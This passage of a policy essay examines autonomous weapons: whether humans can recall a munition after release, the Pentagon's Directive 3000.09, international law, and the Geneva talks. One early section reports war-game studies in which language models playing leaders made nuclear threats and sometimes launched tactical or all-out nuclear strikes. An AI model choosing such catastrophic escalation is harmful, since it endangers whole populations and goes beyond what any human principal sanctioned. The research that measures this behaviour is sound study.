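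Another game, run by CNAS and Hoover, examined a confrontation in the South China Sea between large uncrewed fleets. The experts concluded that the United States should adopt safety rules for its uncrewed vessels and aircraft even if China refused to, or agreed and then cheated. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander who convened the game, thought the United States would give up little by adopting the rules, because its forces would probably program their machines that way anyway. This resembles the last column of the table, where caution is the better choice whatever the rival does. However, such rules are easier to follow when avoiding collisions in peacetime than during a battle.

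Researchers have also let language models play the leaders. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), every model made nuclear threats, and 95 per cent of the simulations included tactical nuclear strikes. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Google's Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the two cases involving GPT-5.2 resulted from a rule that simulated accidents.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got different results. Their models found ways out of a border crisis between two nuclear powers, even when one side received extra tactical weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The researchers ran each version only a few times and let the models write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they can't be sure what made the difference. If the goal made the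 difference, this is a warning for anyone who programs a weapon, because a weapon is always given a goal. But these models were acting as presidents and generals, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a ship's defensive software would do.

### Why commanders might want to keep control

Sauer argues that the long-term risks of unregulated autonomy far outweigh the short-term military gains, partly because the advantage won't last. Autonomy is mainly software, which is cheap to copy and possible to steal, and universities and technology companies produce most of the innovation, rather than arms firms. A great power that leads the race might therefore have only a short lead before it faces swarms of cheap weapons from much weaker enemies. In the table's terms, *A* shrinks as others catch up, while *R* remains.

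He also expects autonomous weapons to bring new weaknesses. An enemy could deceive their sensors. Complex military software also contains thousands of errors, and without a human supervisor, one of them could spread through a connected force before anyone noticed.

Sauer's case would be more convincing if he could show how large these risks are. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that most writing on AI and war dwells on dangers such as "flash wars" and neglects the bargaining advantages that AI could bring. A government that expects to lose a war next year may reasonably care more about gaining a short lead than about who copies its weapons later. Ukraine is roughly in this position and has good reason to accept risks that the United States can avoid.

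Schwencke (2026), in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, maintains that for the United States the preference for a human on the loop is "more than a normative one". Commanders have practical reasons for it. They want weapons that behave predictably and do not kill their own troops, and they may need to call off an attack because a ceasefire has begun. If munitions that can fly for four hours are already in the air and nobody can recall them, negotiators must either delay the ceasefire by four hours or accept that it may begin with violations.

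Past decisions suggest that armed forces act on such reasons. The Pentagon refused to field LOCAAS because it feared mistakes. The US Air Force chose control over speed in wartime when it restrained the Patriot crews after the shootdowns of 2003. The competition argument implies that this choice is too risky for armies, but speed was easy to give up in that case because no more ballistic missiles came.

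### Which missions reward a weapon beyond recall?

Petraeus and Flanagan are writing about approval, which is different from recall. A munition can attack without waiting for approval and still carry a receiver for an order to stop. The receiver doesn't have to transmit anything that would reveal the munition's position. If its designers let the munition continue when jammed, jamming removes the commander's ability to recall it without stopping the attack.

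Speed and numbers are therefore good reasons to stop having humans approve each attack, but not to give up the ability to recall weapons. A secure receiver for recall orders makes a cheap drone more expensive, and an enemy who broke its encryption could call off a whole swarm. For most munitions, these drawbacks look too small to decide a war.

How much time a military saves by removing the human depends on the mission. At an air show in 2019, the US Air Force presented a simulated attack in which machines passed data about an enemy ship from a satellite to an American destroyer, and the only human decision left was whether to fire. Suppose that decision takes 30 seconds and the missile then flies 200 kilometres at 900 kilometres an hour. The flight takes over 13 minutes, so removing the human would shorten the attack by less than 4 per cent.

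| Mission | What the weapon gains from being beyond recall |
|---|---|
| Defending a ship against missiles | Almost nothing, because the crew is on board and can switch the gun off |
| Striking a bridge or another fixed target | Almost nothing, because a person can choose the target before launch |
| Attacking near friendly troops | Some resistance to jamming, at a high risk of hitting its own side |
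| Hunting mobile launchers behind heavy jamming | Possibly a decisive advantage if no link could get through |
| Hunting submarines in deep water | Often a decisive advantage, because radio barely penetrates seawater |
| Patrolling during a crisis | Perhaps a more frightening threat, at the greatest risk of accidental war |

Hunting launchers is the hardest case because the targets are very important, they move, and the enemy will jam the area around them. But even here, a munition that loses its link only near the target can be recalled for most of its flight. Underwater, this compromise is often unavailable, although losing recall is less worrying there because there are few civilian objects at depth.

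On a crisis patrol, giving up the ability to recall weapons might itself be an advantage. Keating describes a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the US Navy blockaded Cuba. President Kennedy could have programmed machines to fire on any Soviet ship that crossed the line, without waiting for his orders. If Soviet leaders believed this, they might have turned back sooner, just as a driver in a game of chicken can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, extend the idea to nuclear threats, which AI could make more effective.

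Giving up control of a weapon, like throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, puts pressure on an opponent only if the opponent can see that it has happened. If American ships had carried autonomous guns during the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet captain could not have told by looking at a ship whether anyone aboard could still stop them. Kennedy could have announced that nobody could, but he would have had reason to say so even if it were false.

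## What do American policy and international law require?

Rules could slow such a race if they covered the right weapons. Two tests of a rule are whether it requires a human to do anything after a weapon is released and whether it forbids weapons that nobody can recall. American policy does neither, though it makes such weapons harder to approve. International law is less clear, and diplomats are still arguing about what a new agreement should require.

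### Does the Pentagon require a human in the loop?

Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase had never appeared in Pentagon policy, and the revised text does not contain it either. According to Lawfare, some Pentagon leaders also wrongly treated the directive as a barrier to developing autonomous weapons at all.

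The U.S. Department of Defense's current directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander can exercise entirely before releasing the weapon. Human Rights Watch objects that the Pentagon has not defined "appropriate" and that the 2023 revision changed "shall" to "will".

The provision that matters most for recall requires testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within the period and area its commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do this must either end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. A munition with a radio could comply by requesting that input. The required limit need not involve a human, however, because a munition without a radio can also comply if a timer makes it destroy itself.

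It also sets no maximum time or area. Twenty minutes over a desert and six hours over a suburb both satisfy it if the commander intended those limits and the weapon stays within them. The munition that killed ten surrendering soldiers in the earlier example would have complied, because it attacked within the time and area its commander had chosen.

Two other provisions come closer to requiring recall. The weapon's controls must give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions, although a switch that works only before launch might be enough. The directive also applies the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior." This would exclude an AI weapon with no communications link if a person had to deactivate it, but the principle does not specify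 who or what must do so. The advisory board that drafted it in 2019 had written "human or automated", which would allow software to shut itself down. The principle also covers only AI, so it may not apply to a Harpy, which simply searches for radar signals.

The directive lists jamming and lost communications among the possible causes of failure. Designers and testers must therefore consider what a munition does when it loses its link, but no rule specifies whether it should break off or continue its attack. The U.S. Department of Defense also sets no fixed error rate. It asks them to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking.

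### Six approvals from four officials

Most autonomous weapons need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before the armed forces field it, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman must approve it.

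In the first review, these officials check that the design allows for human judgment, that the weapon will stay within its set time and area, and that its targeting method accounts for the risk to everything else. They also want a preliminary legal review and a plan for realistic tests. By the second review, the tests must be complete and the training ready. Someone must be monitoring for changes in surroundings or data that could cause failures, and engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly. Officials don't have to check in either review whether anyone can recall the weapon in flight.

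The directive exempts four kinds of system from the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by shooting at objects, such as incoming missiles
- operator-supervised weapons that shoot at objects to defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for instance by jamming them.

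The two exemptions for autonomous weapons that can destroy things both require an operator who can intervene. A loitering munition that no one can recall qualifies for neither, so it needs all six approvals. This is the main way American policy treats the loss of recall as a reason for caution.

But the reviews depend mainly on who selects the target, and many weapons beyond recall never reach them.

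| Weapon | Does it need senior review? | Can anyone stop it after release? |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx defending its own ship | No, because it is supervised defence | Yes, the crew can switch it off |
| Missile fired at a chosen tank | No, because it is semi-autonomous | Often not |
| CAPTOR-type mine | No, because the directive excludes mines | No |
| Tank-hunting munition with a radio | Yes | Yes, while the link works |
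| Tank-hunting munition without a radio | Yes | No |

Software makes the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons harder to police. Noah Tan observes in Just Security that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. An instruction to the crew then keeps the weapon out of review. Commanders are supposed to get specific approval before using it any other way, but an instruction is much easier to abandon in a losing battle than a limit built into the hardware.

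In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior reviews. The weapon must still meet the requirements for testing, legal review and limits on time and area, but the senior reviewers outside the programme no longer check that it does. A waiver is easiest to justify in wartime, when armies also feel the most pressure to do without supervisors.

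An updated weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that officials approved. This partly answers the question that Jack Shanahan's rule against first use in combat leaves open, but the Pentagon still decides what "substantially" means. In *Winning by the Rules*, Wood and Hamilton (2026) write that testing a machine-learning system can take longer than building its next version. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that review starts during development instead of at the end. This would probably catch some problems earlier, but companies could ignore the advice.

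Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are in practice. The Pentagon has revealed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The directive is also internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it itself.

### Did the Pentagon replace the directive in 2026?

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave Pete Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and required him to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether he met the 3 September deadline. On 23 September, Wood and Hamilton still described the senior review as current policy, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to what the Pentagon requires.

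The memorandum gives some idea of what a new version of the directive might contain. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and orders faster adoption of AI, which suggests lighter reviews. But it also requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed." On a strict reading, a munition with no link fails this test, because nobody can monitor or correct it in flight. On a looser reading, the army could pass by studying what the munition hit and correcting the next one. The new directive will have to adopt one of these readings or leave the ambiguity in place.

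The memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable or degrade AI that American forces depend on. This requirement probably reflects the dispute with Anthropic. It restricts suppliers and does not affect whether a commander can recall a weapon.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former Marine, objected to the speed of the rewrite. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. He feared friendly fire and civilian deaths, and thought an accident might lead an ally to withdraw American access to its bases. An enemy could cause such an accident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly, DefenseScoop reports.

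Gallego also wrote that the existing directive ensures that weapons "allow for termination". This is true only in a limited sense, because a weapon can satisfy the rule by ending its own engagement when its time runs out. Someone who wants a human to be able to stop every autonomous weapon would have to add that requirement to the 2023 text.

### The duty to cancel an attack

The law of armed conflict applies regardless of Pentagon policy. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out to be non-military or specially protected, or if the expected civilian harm turns out to be excessive. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but customary law binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, and the Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law found a similar duty to do "everything feasible" to cancel such an attack.

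Neither text explains what happens if nobody can cancel it.

On one reading, the duty binds only people who can act on it. Many governments, including Britain's, define feasible measures as those that are practically possible, taking military needs into account. Cancelling an artillery attack is not practically possible after the shell is fired, yet nobody concludes that artillery is illegal. By the same reasoning, a munition that cannot be recalled would be lawful as long as the commander took enough care before launching it. The words "becomes apparent" support this reading, because nothing becomes apparent to a commander who receives no pictures.

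On the other reading, attackers are accountable for giving up the ability to cancel an attack, because the duty to take precautions also covers the choice of weapon, including the choice to leave out a receiver. The first reading also has the odd consequence that an army could reduce its legal duties by arranging to know less about its own attacks.

The second reading seems better for a munition that flies for hours, but it does not produce a complete ban. Suppose a commander can choose between two munitions that differ only in whether they carry a receiver. In 12 of 100 missions, something changes after launch that makes the attack unlawful, and in 5 of those 12, headquarters finds out in time to cancel the attack. The receiver could prevent up to 5 unlawful attacks. If both munitions would do the job, the commander would find it hard to justify using the one without a receiver.

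If enemy jamming would block every signal, the receiver would prevent nothing, and she would have to consider whether a smaller area, a shorter flight or a different weapon could achieve the same result. If none could, she could lawfully launch only if the expected civilian harm was not excessive. Her estimate of that harm would have to include people who might arrive after the launch.

Software could help her meet these duties. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual interprets the rules as binding people, not weapons, so a munition that detects a bus and breaks off its attack has not made a legal judgment. But choosing such a munition may be one of the precautions she is legally required to take.

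Existing law requires a human to supervise a weapon after release only where supervision is feasible and would reduce harm to civilians. Whether a weapon that cannot be recalled is lawful depends on what else the army could have used, and outsiders will rarely know that.

### China's five features

China has a definition that puts recall near the centre. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it proposed that a lethal autonomous weapon should have at least five basic features:

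1. It carries enough force to kill.
2. No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
3. Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
4. It kills and injures regardless of the conditions, the setting or the target.
5. It learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what humans expect.

A ban limited to weapons with all five features would cover almost nothing that armies use or want. The table applies the last four features to weapons discussed earlier, all of which are or can be lethal.

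| Weapon | No human control | Cannot be terminated | Attacks regardless of target | Learns beyond expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx with its crew | No | No | No | No |
| Harpy | Yes, after launch | Often | No, only radars | No |
| Tank-hunting munition without a radio | Yes, after launch | Yes, until its time runs out | No, only its target profile | No |
| Drone that struck Zaporizhzhia | Yes, after launch | Apparently | No, if it had been trained to find certain objects | No sign of it |

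The fourth feature excludes the most weapons. Existing law already forbids a weapon that attacks regardless of target, so a ban limited to such weapons would add very little. Few commanders would want a weapon with the fifth feature. Even the entries in the "no human control" column are open to dispute, because China could argue that the person who launched a Harpy took part in its task.

Breaking Defense describes the Chinese view more briefly: only systems that "do not have any human oversight and cannot be terminated" count. This has allowed China to claim that it supports a ban while excluding the vast majority of autonomous weapons from it. An army could avoid even this shorter definition by installing a receiver that it expected the enemy to jam.

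A ban based on the third feature alone would cover many more weapons. It would apply to any weapon that nobody can terminate, which includes the Harpy when it has no link but also artillery shells. Diplomats could exclude the shells by banning only weapons that both select their own targets and cannot be terminated. Those are roughly the weapons at issue in the dispute over recall, and China's list already includes the main criterion, that nobody can terminate the weapon.

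In 2022 China divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which have the five features, and acceptable ones, which humans can suspend at any time. A tank-hunting munition with no radio fits neither category, because it doesn't have all five features but humans can't suspend it after launch.

### What the Red Cross would ban

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) starts from the concern that people who use these weapons probably won't know who or what they will strike, or when and where (*A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). Since 2021 it has proposed two bans and a set of limits.

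The first ban would cover unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The clearest case would be a munition that kept learning during its mission. An image classifier is harder to place, because engineers may be able to measure how often it fails on a test range but not explain why it failed on a particular truck. What the ban covers would depend on whether a good test record counts as understanding.

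The second would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The munition over the trenches would be illegal even if it became accurate enough to recognise every surrender. A munition that attacks tanks would still be allowed, although it kills the crew. Anyone who objects to death by machine on grounds of dignity will find this hard to accept. But there is a good practical reason for the distinction, because a tank remains a military object whatever its crew is doing, whereas a soldier becomes a protected person by raising his hands.

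For weapons outside the two bans, the ICRC proposes a combination of limits. States could restrict targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. They could limit how long a weapon operates, how large an area it covers and how many attacks it makes, and confine it to places without civilians. They could also require human supervisors who can intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

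The limit on targets would have ruled out a weapon programmed to attack the fuel tanks of a civilian gas station in Zaporizhzhia. It would also rule out a munition that Brennan Deveraux imagines, which may attack any group of three or more vehicles.

The last limit requires human supervision after release, so on its face it would forbid an autonomous weapon that nobody can recall. But because the ICRC proposes combining the limits, a government could argue that supervision is unnecessary if the area is very small and the flight very short. This might be right for a weapon over deep water. For weapons used over a town, a treaty would need to state that time limits cannot replace the power to intervene. Otherwise, armies with strong reasons to leave out a radio link would rely on a timer instead.

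### The experts' text

Governments have discussed these proposals mainly at the CCW in Geneva, which works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. Its group of governmental experts had a three-year mandate to write "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether that instrument would be binding.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft as of December 2025, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This is close to the American definition and has no condition about termination. China could have blocked it but did not, although the experts noted that nothing was final until they had agreed on everything. The definition only sets which weapons the talks cover, so China could still insist that a ban apply to fewer of them. The ICRC (2026) urged governments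 not to weaken the definition in the later draft report.

The draft proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. This is stronger than the Pentagon's wording, which mentions only judgment. But "context appropriate" allows the amount of control to vary, and does not rule out a context in which no control is needed after the weapon is released.

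The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, later told the conference's preparatory committee about the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript. According to another transcript, Turkey joined the consensus but said that the report's references to control and human judgment created no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use.

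Turkey's reading of the text would allow a weapon that no human can recall. A government that wanted stricter rules could accept the same words and argue that, in the context of a six-hour search over a city, someone must always be able to stop the weapon. The compromise was probably possible only because the wording allows both interpretations, and it leaves the question of recall to whoever drafts the next text.

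Campaigners had hoped for a firmer draft. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) records a call in January to ban systems that do not allow meaningful human control. The ICRC also wanted additions, but thought the draft was already a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty.

### Where governments stand

The United States and Russia oppose new binding rules and argue that existing law is enough, ThePrint reports. Under President Biden, the United States promoted a voluntary declaration on military AI, which 45 other countries had endorsed by November 2023, according to Breaking Defense. The declaration lists deactivating a system that behaves in unintended ways as an example of a safeguard, but no government has to adopt it. Russia accepts in principle that humans should keep control of weapons, but wants each state to decide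 how. A Russian commander could then treat a programmed flight path as sufficient control.

China has not endorsed the American declaration. It prefers the Geneva talks, where it has a veto, to the UN General Assembly, where it does not.

Britain uses the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control" but defines it flexibly. In its defence doctrine, quoted on the Australian army's website The Cove, Britain promises such control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Someone who plans an attack and launches the weapon is clearly involved, so this wording alone does not require that anyone be able to recall the weapon. British governments have also long argued that existing law is sufficient.

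Peru wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons. In 2020 Human Rights Watch counted both Peru and China among 30 countries that had called for one. But Peru would gain little from China's support unless the two governments first agreed on which weapons to ban, because a ban based on the five features would still allow nearly every weapon that worries Peru.

Support for negotiations has grown quickly among CCW members. The ICRC (2025) counted 39 that considered the experts' text ready to serve as a basis for negotiations. By August 2026, 66 members held that view, and more than 70 states in all, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). That month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric jointly urged governments to use the November review conference to move towards binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

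In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. This is weak evidence of momentum, because 164 states had voted in 2023 for an earlier resolution that mainly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution, Russia voted against it and China abstained. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, so a government can support one and keep building the weapons.

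The review conference in November gave the experts two years to draft an instrument but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. They could produce a new protocol, which would bind the states that joined it, or a non-binding political statement. The mandate is a step forward because the experts must now draft the instrument itself, not just its elements. But members that oppose a treaty lost very little, because they can still block the result.

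States that lose patience with the CCW could negotiate a treaty outside it. After talks there failed to produce a ban on anti-personnel mines, a group of governments agreed on one separately in 1997, and others did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. Each treaty now binds more than a hundred states, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither.
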